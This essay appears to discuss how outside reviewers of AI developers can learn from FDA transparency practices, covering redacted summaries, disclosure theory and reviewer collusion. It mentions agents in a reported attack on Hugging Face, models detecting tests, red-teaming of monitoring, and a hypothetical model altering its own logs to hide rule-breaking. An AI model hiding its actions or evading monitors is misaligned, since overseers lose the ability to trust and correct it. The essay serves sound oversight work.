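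The health department's inspector general then looked for similar problems in 24 accelerated approvals. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identified concerns with three, which the FDA had approved despite objections from its own reviewers, an advisory committee or both. Three in 24 is not a reliable estimate of how common such cases are, because the investigators deliberately included ten drugs that had already raised concerns. The inspector general recommended that the FDA keep better records of its meetings with companies, and had closed that recommendation as implemented by May 2026.

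### How often the FDA departs from a vote

The FDA's approval of aducanumab against its advisers' vote was unusual. Daval and colleagues examined 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and could compare the vote with the agency's action in 298 cases. The FDA acted in line with the vote in 262 of them, or 88%. Earlier studies of other periods, using somewhat different methods, found that it departed from the advice 22% to 28% of the time.

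The agency departs from negative votes more often than from positive ones. By November 2022, it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that its advisory committees supported and 20 of the 60 that they opposed. Those 20 approvals did not necessarily overrule the committees, because the median time from a negative vote to an approval was 700 days, long enough for a company to produce new evidence. Only 8 of 66 drugs with a negative vote won approval within a year, including aducanumab, which took seven months.

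Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may often agree with its advisers because it finds them convincing, because they correctly predict its decisions, or because it organizes meetings to favor the answer it wants. The figures fit all three explanations. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the same study as showing that, to protect its reputation, the agency avoids calling a committee back before a controversial reversal. The study shows that the agency rarely called committees back, but it has no direct evidence of the motive.

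The FDA also asks for advice less often than it used to. It held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. In September 2025, KFF Health News reported that George Tidmarsh, then the agency's head of drug evaluation, wanted to stop convening panels to vote on individual drugs. A regulator that can choose when to hold a meeting can avoid those it expects to be awkward, and a high rate of agreement at the remaining meetings would not reveal this.

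### Antidepressant trials in FDA reviews and in journals

Turner and colleagues tested what doctors would miss by reading only medical journals. They collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies that other colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a published article on each trial and wrote to the companies when they found none.

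| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, and in 48 of them (94%) the drug appeared to have worked. According to the FDA, the drug had worked in only 38 of 74 trials (51%). On average the drugs beat a placebo in both sources, but by 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's reviews, so the journals overstated the benefit by about a third.

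The 11 misleading articles show why it matters that companies have to specify their methods in advance. In each case, the trial had failed on the outcome the company originally chose, and the article highlighted a more favorable one. Nine of the articles left out the original outcome. Readers could hardly have noticed this from the articles, but the FDA had the original plans on file.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. Either way, the published articles gave a false picture, even if most were accurate. Reporting has since partly improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found that journals had transparently reported all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants but only 7 of the 15 negative ones.

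### Rejection letters and press releases

The 2008 study covered only approved drugs, because the FDA did not publish its reviews of drugs it had turned down. The public mostly had to rely on companies for information about those drugs. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) measured how well the companies' announcements informed the public. Lurie and colleagues did the research at the FDA, which gave them access to the confidential letters.

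One study compared 61 complete response letters, sent between 2008 and 2013, with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 separate statements about what was wrong with the applications, and only 93 of these (14%) had matching statements in the press releases. The company issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13, the release matched nothing in the letter.

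The companies omitted most of the letters' statements, even on serious matters. They disclosed 15% of the statements about safety and 16% of those about whether the drug worked. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the seven press releases mentioned this. *The many problems of the research enterprise* (Doshi, 2015) noted that no company published the letter itself.

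*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), also written by FDA staff, similarly found that companies had disclosed the existence of 16 out of 103 letters and just 5% of the agency's reasons for refusing to file.

In 2025 the FDA began to publish rejection letters itself. The first batch, in July, contained more than 200 letters about drugs that it had later approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that most of them were already public. The second batch, on 4 September, was a bigger change because its 89 letters were about pending or withdrawn applications. Such letters had never been publicly accessible before, according to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025). The agency promised in its announcement to release future letters promptly, with company names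 but without trade secrets.

If a company plays down a rejection, investors and reporters can now compare its press release with the rejection letter. But the law requires the agency to publish an action package only for approvals. The promise to publish rejections promptly is agency policy, which a later administration could reverse without Congress.

### Industry fees

Fees from drug companies, which Congress introduced in 1992, now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's human drug program. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator. Both conditions put the FDA in a better position than a private AI evaluator whose client can replace it.

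The FDA still depends on the industry as a whole. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with companies over targets such as review speed. Fixed fees also don't prevent officials from growing too close to a company. Biogen could not have bought a better result by paying a higher fee, yet FDA staff helped write the company's side of the case.

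### What AI reviewers could copy

Several researchers have considered the FDA as a model for AI. Stein and Dunlop (2023), in *Safe before sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended that regulators get direct access to safety evidence and that mandatory industry fees help pay for oversight. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) were more skeptical in *An FDA for AI?*, partly because it is hard to define the product that a regulator would approve and because the possible harms are so uncertain. (Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA.)

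AI reviewers could adopt some of the FDA's practices without waiting for an approval system:

- They could publicly register their tests before running them, which goes a step further than the UK AI Security Institute's practice of drafting headline claims in advance. Outsiders could then notice when a planned report never appeared.
- They could publish dissent. When METR reported what most of its team had concluded about Anthropic's pace, a short signed note from anyone who disagreed would have helped readers judge how firm the conclusion was.
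- They could refuse to let managers, ministers or developers change a specialist's review once it is final. Officials could still disagree with it in a separate memo.
- They could keep a log of their contacts with the developer and publish a count.
- They could write their findings separately from the developer's. When a developer summarizes an outside test in its own system card, readers have much the same difficulty as the committee had with the joint briefing document.

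A public hearing would be harder to arrange but probably worth trying. An AI committee could question a developer and its reviewer in the same room, and go into closed session for anything that would help an attacker or a competitor. Experts without ties to developers are scarce, and publishing waivers, as the FDA does, is a reasonable way to handle that. The committee would also need a rule about when it meets, since a developer or agency that controlled the timing could stop calling meetings.

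### What AI review lacks

The largest gap is the lack of compulsory submission. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished trials because companies had to register them with the FDA. A reviewer who sees only the tests that a developer chooses to share is more like a doctor reading journals, and could accurately summarize a misleading selection. The European Commission's power to evaluate models partly closes this gap.

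AI also has few agreed endpoints. Psychiatrists argue about how well their rating scales capture depression, but a company and the FDA can agree on a scale before a trial and then see whether the drug beats the placebo. There is no comparable agreement on how to measure whether a model would undermine human control. A model's score on a test for deception is more like the reduction in amyloid plaque, because it matters only if it predicts what the model will do in real use. The aducanumab dispute suggests that publishing more data would not settle a disagreement about that prediction, since the FDA and its advisers had seen much the same data and still disagreed about whether removing plaque helps patients.

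The FDA's 30-day deadline for publishing a review starts when it approves the drug, so the agency cannot delay publication by claiming that the review needs more work. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model, so no official decision starts a deadline for the reviewer. Lawmakers could use the release date instead, but that would miss models that a company keeps for internal use, much as the FDA's publication rules long missed the drugs it rejected. To cover those models, the deadline would have to run from an earlier event, such as the day when most of a company's staff get access.

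Finally, a drug stays the same while the FDA reviews it. The pill that patients take after approval contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial, and the company needs the agency's agreement before making major manufacturing changes. An AI developer, however, can retrain a model, loosen a filter or connect the model to new tools within days. METR published its review of the risk from Anthropic's July models in November, and by the end of a review as long as the FDA's, the company could easily have a better model. Reviewers can reduce the problem by naming the exact version and settings they tested and having the developer save a copy, but readers would still need to know how much the model now in use differs from that version. Unlike drugs, some models can also detect that they are being tested.

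## Writing a public summary of evidence that cannot be shown

A reader of an FDA file can usually follow the reviewers' reasoning because the law limits what the agency may cut. Reviewers of AI systems have no similar law. A developer may let them publish a few pages about evidence that has to stay private, and they have to decide how much of it to push to publish and how to describe the rest.

### Cotra's case for evidence transparency

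In September 2026, Cotra used the term "evidence transparency" for the proposal that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers could then judge hard scientific questions for themselves instead of relying on the evaluators' judgment.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about each other's safety methods to copy them. They now rarely share such details privately, for social and legal reasons, and what they publish is often too general to use. Scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards, and might weigh safety against speed differently, since a catastrophe would harm them too but they stand to gain much less from faster progress. Finally, the public could judge the evaluators themselves.

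Much of the debate about outside reviewers is about how they could verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks producing evidence matters more for now, because most of the claims are too vague to verify. If a developer says its monitoring catches serious misbehavior by its agents, nobody can confirm or refute this until someone decides what counts as serious and how much the monitoring has to catch. But a reviewer can still attack the monitoring and report what gets past it. METR says its staff did this for three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026 and, with a Redwood Research employee, for three weeks at OpenAI that autumn. They found new vulnerabilities both times.

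Cotra is probably right about most questions about loss of control. But some promises are already precise enough to verify, such as a promise to pause a training run until a certain date, and Cotra accepts that checking such promises is useful.

### When a bare verdict may be better

The alternative is for experts to publish their conclusion and keep the evidence to themselves. There are at least four arguments for this.

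Developers usually withhold evidence to protect trade secrets and prevent misuse. The concern about trade secrets complicates Cotra's hope that competitors will learn safety methods from public reports, because they could also learn how to build stronger models from them. Publishing only a verdict is also faster than publishing a full report. METR's report on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident came out about six weeks after the events it covered, which is quick for an investigation but slow for a warning.

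The last argument is that most readers cannot evaluate raw data. The investigators of that incident found excerpts from the agents' reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of context. A reader who sees only an excerpt could easily mistake a harmless line for a sinister one, or the reverse.

These arguments are good reasons to withhold particular facts, such as the steps of an attack. They hardly apply to facts about the review itself, since a criminal gains nothing from learning how many days the reviewers had. If the data is hard to understand, that is a better reason to explain it than to withhold it, because some readers are experts.

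### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", and that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The offices did not name the affected algorithms or give any evidence.

The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of classified and other sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In the release, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency wrote of a "significant threat" from the discoveries and quantum computers together. Both statements can be true, because an adversary may copy encrypted secrets now and decrypt them years later, which matters more to a spy agency than to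 a bank customer. But the agencies did not explain this, and Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Later statements added a little:

- Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Whitehouse would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.
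- NIST (2026) said it had assessed research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this seems to refer to other research, which Anthropic had already published.
- Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

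Few cases for secrecy are stronger than this one. Publishing the attack could help criminals and foreign spies until everyone has replaced the weak encryption. Even the two companies that found the weaknesses don't expect to finish moving their own systems off it until the first half of 2027.

Yet the agencies may have given away part of the secret while telling the public very little. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. The same day, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from this guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Valsorda thought RSA, an older method, might still do as a stopgap.

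Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too (Constantin, *Prince*, 2026). A business that relies on RSA would have got different advice from two well-informed people and could not check either. Soghoian fears that such confusion will lead to rushed upgrades that knock out important systems.

By contrast, on 30 November Anthropic had published its papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards. Within days, outside cryptographers had read them and judged them interesting but no threat to encryption in use.

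The agencies could have told the public more about their assessment without revealing more about the flaw. They could have named the specialists who checked it or at least said how many there were, reported whether they agreed, and given a date for the next update.

### Outside testers' summaries in system cards

A developer's system card often includes a short summary of what outside testers found. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's ability to deceive, plan laboratory work, hack and work for long periods without help. Unlike the results of a long investigation, such summaries usually come out with the model, when customers are deciding whether to use it.

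Readers of jointly written summaries, such as the FDA's briefing document with Biogen, cannot tell whose judgment the wording reflects. METR avoids this problem for some tests by publishing its own summaries, including those for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so readers can compare the two accounts.

OpenAI used a better format for gpt-oss, its models with downloadable weights. It asked outside assessors to review its methods instead of repeating its expensive experiments. It then listed which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. METR, one of the assessors, published an account of its own recommendations. This format takes up little space and shows readers where the developer and its assessors disagreed.

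A summary should also disclose any compensation the assessor received. OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, and that some decline. It says compensation never depends on the result. If a summary doesn't mention compensation, readers should probably assume that the assessor accepted some.

### The Hugging Face investigation as a report

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is dozens of pages long. Cotra, one of its three investigators, considers it a fairly successful attempt at evidence transparency and tells careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

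That is a little generous, because readers have not seen the agents' transcripts. But METR did give readers a lot of information, and it separated what OpenAI had told the investigators from what the investigators had checked themselves. For example, OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators wrote that they had noticed no evidence of redaction.

METR was also open about how OpenAI had selected the data. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way could make the agents look more single-minded than they were. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board where the attack was organized. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript.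 They concluded they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The three reviewers disclosed in their account of their methods that there was far too much text for them to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The agents made mistakes, once leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied.

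The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, which lets readers tell the agents' own words from METR's. At the top of the report, METR wrote that apart from the redactions it had noted, OpenAI had removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

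This statement is useful, but it depends on METR's view of what was important. OpenAI also suggested changes beyond redactions, and METR edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR did not list these edits, so readers cannot judge their effect. It admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It did not publish its prompts or code.

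METR also did not vouch for OpenAI's own report on the incident, which came out the same day. The investigators had not seen that report in advance. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed even with both reports out.

### What a good summary contains

Most reviewers will have less room than METR did, but they can fit the essentials into a page. The examples in the table come from the Hugging Face report unless otherwise noted.

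| What to state | Why readers need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Readers may mistake an answer to a narrow question for a general assurance | Seven questions, with a list of topics left out |
| Who chose it | A developer may steer reviewers away from an awkward subject | OpenAI added the question of whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehavior |
| Access given and refused | A reviewer cannot find a problem in records it never saw | Interviews with nine researchers, but no chance to query the main model |
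| Dates | Models and safeguards change quickly | Three visits between 29 July and 16 August, mostly about events of 7 to 13 July |
| Methods | Experts can judge whether the review would have caught the problem | AI agents did much of the analysis |
| Findings, with their uncertainty | A number without a margin of error looks firmer than it is | The estimate that the data covered a bit over 90% of activity |
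| Dissent within the team | A unanimous finding deserves more confidence than a narrow majority | The FDA's published memos on aducanumab |
| What the developer removed | Readers need to know that there is a gap, and what kind | The limit of 30 excerpts |
| Whether the conclusions rest on it | A missing detail matters less than a missing reason | The statement at the top of the report |

The choice of questions deserves particular care, because a reviewer that never publishes a general list of them can drop one without anyone noticing. METR published a general list of questions for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed on the scope with OpenAI. Anyone can compare that list with the agreed scope and see that the investigation left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other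 circumstances.

### From private report to public summary

A reviewer with confidential findings could work in this order:

1. Before seeing the evidence, write down the questions and what result would count as a serious problem. Get the developer to agree in writing that the summary may describe the scope, access and terms of the review.
2. Write the full private report first, with the evidence for each claim. If the reviewer starts with the public version, it may leave out things that the developer would have allowed.
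3. Go through the secret facts one at a time and make the smallest change that protects each of them. A range can replace an exact number, and a paraphrase can replace a quotation. If nothing else works, leave a visible gap and describe what kind of fact is missing.
4. Show the draft to two people who have not seen the evidence. Ask one to explain what the finding means, and ask the other, who should be an expert, to guess the secret. The December cryptography warning might have failed both tests.
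5. Invite anyone on the team who disagrees to add a signed sentence or two.
6. Send the draft to the developer and keep a record of every change it requests. Write the redaction statement last, when the reviewer knows what has gone.

This takes time. If people are in danger, the reviewer should issue a short warning at once, with a date for the fuller summary.

### One finding written three ways

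Suppose a reviewer discovers that an unreleased model sometimes breaks a rule during coding work and then alters its own log to hide this. The model alters the log through a flaw in a widely used logging tool, and the flaw has to stay secret until someone fixes it. The reviewer found altered logs in 18 of 600 sessions. After the developer retrained the model, the reviewer found none in another 600. The reviewer had decided beforehand that the model should not work unsupervised unless the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

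A vague summary might read:

> We reviewed the model's behavior in internal use. Following improvements by the developer, we have no significant concerns.

An adequate one would give the main result:

> The model altered its own logs in 18 of 600 coding sessions. The developer retrained it, and we found no altered logs in another 600 sessions. We cannot describe how the model altered the logs. The developer removed some technical details from this summary.

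A strong one would let readers judge the result:

> We chose to ask whether the model hides rule-breaking from staff. The developer limited us to coding work and refused us logs from before September. We drew 600 sessions at random from September and compared each log with a copy that the model could not change. The model had altered 18 logs (3%; 95% confidence interval 1.9% to 4.7%). The developer retrained it on 5 October, and we found no altered logs in 600 random sessions from later that month. The true rate is therefore probably below 1 in 200, but we cannot tell whether it is below 1 in 1,000, the limit we had set for unsupervised work. One of our four members suspects that the model has learned to hide its actions in a way our comparison would miss. The developer removed our description of how the model altered the logs, and we agree that publishing it now would be dangerous. Our view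 that the model acted deliberately depends partly on that description, but our counts do not.

The strong version gives an attacker no more help in finding the flaw than the adequate one, because nearly everything it adds is about the review. Its conclusion is also less reassuring. If the retrained model still altered one log in 1,000, the reviewer would have about a 55% chance of seeing no altered logs in 600 sessions (0.999^600). The reviewer would need about 3,000 clean sessions to be reasonably confident that the rate was below the limit.

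Readers learn little from "no significant concerns" in the vague summary because nobody has said what would count as significant. The reviewer could have written it after 600 clean sessions or after 3,000, or even before the retraining if it considered 3% tolerable.

It also leaves out the number of sessions the reviewer examined. Writers sometimes give only the number of bad cases, which is little better, because 18 altered logs in 600 sessions suggest a habit, while 18 in 6 million might be a rare accident.

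The adequate summary has a subtler fault, because "some technical details" could mean a file name or half of the results, and readers can't tell which. The reviewer can fix this by stating what kind of information is missing and roughly how much, as METR did with its table of redacted evidence from Anthropic. If the developer won't allow that, the reviewer should at least tell readers that it wanted to describe the gap but could not.

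## How much a reader should trust a summary

Even a clear summary with a full redaction statement can be wrong, because the reviewer may have missed a problem, or found it and softened the report. Simple probability shows how much each possibility should lower a reader's trust in a reassuring result. The numbers in this section are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI reviewers.

### What a reassuring report is worth

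Suppose a reviewer looks for one serious problem and publishes either a reassuring report or an adverse one. Three probabilities matter:

- **d** is the chance that the reviewer detects the problem if it is real.
- **f** is the chance of a false alarm if there is no problem.
- **s** is the chance that an adverse finding turns into a reassuring report before the public reads it, whether the developer, an official or the reviewer's own caution is responsible.

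If the problem is real, the public reads about it only if the reviewer detects it and the finding survives, which has a probability of d(1 − s). Otherwise the public reads a reassuring report. The same reasoning with f covers the case where there is no problem. A reassuring report therefore multiplies the odds of a problem by:

[1 − d(1 − s)] / [1 − f(1 − s)]

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a problem, which is odds of 0.25, and f is 0.05. If the reviewer is skilled and free to report (d = 0.9, s = 0), the formula gives 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. The odds fall to 0.026, a probability of about 2.6%.

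| Reviewer | d | s | Chance of a problem after a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and free to report | 0.9 | 0 | 2.6% |
| Skilled, but half of its adverse findings turn into reassuring reports | 0.9 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Detects half of real problems and is free to report | 0.5 | 0 | 12% |
| Detects half, and half of those findings turn into reassuring reports | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16% |

A skilled reviewer with a bad contract thus tells a reader about as much as a mediocre one with a good contract. A mediocre reviewer with a bad contract should lower a reader's estimate of the risk only slightly, say from 20% to 16%, which hardly justifies a headline saying that outside experts found the model safe.

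Readers can sometimes estimate d from what a reviewer discloses. A reviewer with 50 test runs, for example, has about a 39% chance of catching a model that sabotages one task in 100. Estimating s is harder. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and at least two contained conclusions the company would not have liked. This shows that adverse findings can become public, but not how many stayed private.

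### Why bad news is usually more convincing

If a reviewer detects a real problem with probability d, raises a false alarm with probability f, and has bad news go unpublished with probability s, then an adverse report appears with probability d(1 − s) when the problem is real and f(1 − s) when it is not. The factor (1 − s) cancels, so a published adverse report multiplies the odds of a real problem by d/f, however often bad news goes unpublished. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the odds rise tenfold, which takes the probability from 20% to about 71%. An adverse report from a mediocre reviewer can therefore be useful evidence even when that reviewer's reassurance is nearly worthless.

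This assumes that true and false alarms are equally likely to disappear, but they may not be. Suppose a developer reads the draft and talks the reviewer out of four in five false alarms by pointing to the facts, but cannot talk it out of any true ones. The remaining adverse reports are even more convincing, and the probability rises to 93%. If the developer instead blocks four in five true findings and lets the false ones through, the probability rises only to 33%. A developer's accuracy check should therefore make bad news more believable if the reviewer can reject the developer's corrections, but a veto may make it less believable.

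Readers also need to know what a negative finding covers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, faulted Anthropic's argument but not its conclusion that the risk was very low, so it is strong evidence of gaps in the argument but weak evidence of danger. It also covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Claude Mythos Preview.

The result no longer holds if the reviewer has a motive to dramatize, as an institute seeking a bigger budget might. If it turns one clean result in ten into an adverse report, then with d = 0.5 and s = 0 it publishes an adverse report 55% of the time when there is a problem and 14.5% of the time when there isn't. An adverse report then raises the probability of a problem from 20% to only 49%, instead of 71%. Also, s no longer cancels, so if half of the institute's real adverse findings go unpublished, the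 probability after an adverse report drops to 38%.

The same institute's reassuring reports are just as informative as before, because it presents clean results as problems equally often whether or not it has missed a real one. They still lower the probability of a problem to 12%. So readers should discount only the findings that suit a reviewer's motive, which requires some idea of what that motive is.

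### When silence is bad news

Sometimes there is no report, and readers have to decide what to infer from its absence. Economists have studied much the same question about sellers who know more than their customers.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterward. A seller with three apples would gain by announcing "at least three", so buyers should assume a silent seller's box is empty. Similarly, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst, the seller does best to tell them the exact number.

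By this reasoning, we should worry about a developer that could easily prove its model safe but doesn't. This applies only if an outsider can check the proof. Grossman contrasts facts such as a doctor's class standing with the boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's claim that its monitoring is robust is similarly vague, but a reviewer could test a claim that the monitoring caught 95 of 100 planted attacks.

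Grossman finds that a full warranty can take the place of disclosure when quality is hard to verify but a breakdown is easy to see. This might work for an AI product that loses customers' files, but it is not much help with the worst risks, because no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar conclusion about a salesman and a buyer, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favorable ones, so the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest of those. That is a good way to read a system card that reports five of 20 comparable tests. If the lowest refusal rate among the five is 90%, a reader should assume the model did no better than 90% on the other 15.

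Milgrom's full-disclosure result requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, which is often impossible. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the business. One explanation is that shareholders don't know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can keep quiet and pass for a manager with none.

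Announcing a review beforehand can greatly change how much a missing report should worry outsiders. Suppose a review has a 90% chance of producing an adverse report if there is a problem and a 5% chance if there isn't, and the developer blocks every adverse report. If outsiders think there was a 30% chance that a review took place, the lack of a report should raise their estimate of a problem from 20% to only 25%. If the developer had announced the review, the lack of a report should raise it to 82%, as much as an adverse report would. Some announced reviews will fail for innocent reasons, such as the departure of a key person. If one in five does, the estimate should rise to 49%, which is still alarming.

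An announcement can also change what the developer publishes. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms will disclose worse news when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has any news. A developer that knows people are waiting for a report may publish a mildly critical one rather than nothing.

In practice, people are less suspicious than these theories assume. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which one player could disclose or withhold information that another needed. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld information had predicted this accurately. Newspaper readers get almost no feedback on their guesses about AI reviews, so a journalist can help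 just by reporting that an expected review hasn't appeared.

### Reviews that can end without a report

METR's Frontier Risk Report named four participants in a pilot from which companies could withdraw silently. Amazon was not among them, but METR may never have invited it, so a reader can infer very little from its absence. Even the timing of evaluations of unreleased models is secret, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). This is reasonable because the dates could reveal an unannounced product, but it also means that outsiders cannot distinguish a review that disappeared from one that was never planned.

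METR's silence in 2023 about GPT-4 and Claude meant even less, since METR was not free to disclose its findings. Anyone who assumed it would have spoken up about a serious problem was mistaken. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

Withholding a bad finding does less damage to the value of published reports than turning it into a reassuring one. If bad findings are only withheld, the reassuring reports still come from reviewers who found nothing, and each is worth as much as before. This stops being true if the developer can commission several reviews and choose which to publish. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a real problem. The developer privately commissions three independent reviews, each with a 50% chance of detecting a real problem and no false alarms, and publishes one that found nothing. The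 reader's estimate should fall only to 18%, whereas a single review that found nothing would have brought it down to 11%.

Repeating a review makes it easier to notice when a company withdraws. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If one of the four original companies is missing from the next report, readers will at least know to ask why.

A better solution is to announce each review when it starts. The announcement could name the reviewer, the developer and the broad question, and give a date by which the reviewer will either report or explain the delay. It would not have to reveal an unreleased product. OpenAI has already named its embedded assessors, and Transluce has said that it will spend six weeks on site. If Transluce has published nothing several months after that, readers will have reason to ask why.

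The main drawback of barring companies from quietly withdrawing from a review is that some might refuse to take part. METR presumably allowed silent withdrawal for that reason, and this was probably justified for a first pilot. The case for allowing it is weaker now that several developers have publicly endorsed outside evaluators.

### Collusion without bribes

A reviewer can also come to side with the developer. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analyzes a principal who wants information, a supervisor who gathers it, and an agent whom the supervisor watches. One example is voters who rely on a government to oversee a regulated company. In a review of an AI developer, the public is the principal, the reviewer is the supervisor, and the developer is the agent.

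If the principal can see every payment, it can pay the supervisor a fixed amount whatever the report says, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie. This stops working when the agent can secretly reward the supervisor. Tirole imagines a production engineer who checks a sample of a worker's output and can underreport the faulty pieces. If good reports bring in more money, the worker and the engineer can share it. In this extreme case, the principal learns nothing from the engineer and would be better off without one.

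Tirole expects such hidden rewards to be mostly non-monetary. For an AI reviewer, they could include continued access or the prospect of a job. Neither side has to propose a deal, and both may sincerely see the result as a good working relationship. A reviewer who is paid a fixed fee, or nothing, may therefore still not be independent.

Long relationships make such coalitions easier to maintain. Tirole thinks this helps explain why organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. It also complicates embedded evaluation, because an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems and will form friendships there during that time.

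Tirole's argument allows one solution. If the principal can later observe an outcome that depends on what the agent actually did, it can tie the supervisor's reward to that outcome. For example, donors could ask reviewers for specific forecasts and check how accurate their earlier ones were before renewing a grant. The forecasts would have to be about fairly common incidents, because by the time a catastrophe had tested one, it would be too late.

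The reviewer and the developer may also collude before the review finds anything. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish misreporting what the supervisor found from agreeing not to look. Misreporting raises s, while not looking lowers d. Not looking is probably harder for outsiders to spot, because every sentence in the report can be true and the developer has nothing to redact. The best clues are a narrow scope and few hours of review.

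A developer that designs the test can get a similar result even if the reviewer is completely honest. Suppose customers will buy a model if they think the chance of a serious problem is at most 10%, and they start at 20%. The model would pass a perfect test 80% of the time. It would pass 89% of the time if the test caught only 56% of real problems and raised no false alarms, and a pass would still lower customers' estimate to 10%, which is low enough for them to buy. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer the weaker test, even if customers know precisely how weak it is.

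### When several reviewers count as one

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a real problem, and three reviewers are free to publish anything they find. Each has a 50% chance of detecting a real problem and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If their errors are independent and all three report no problem, the probability of a problem falls to 3.5%. With one such reviewer, it would fall only to 12%.

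Now suppose that all three reviewers work from the same records, which the developer selected, and that 40% of real problems leave no trace in them. Each reviewer finds five in six of the problems that do leave a trace, so each still detects half of all problems. But three reassuring reports now lower the probability of a problem only to about 10.5%. The second and third reviewers add almost nothing, because no number of reviewers working from these records could detect the problems that left no trace.

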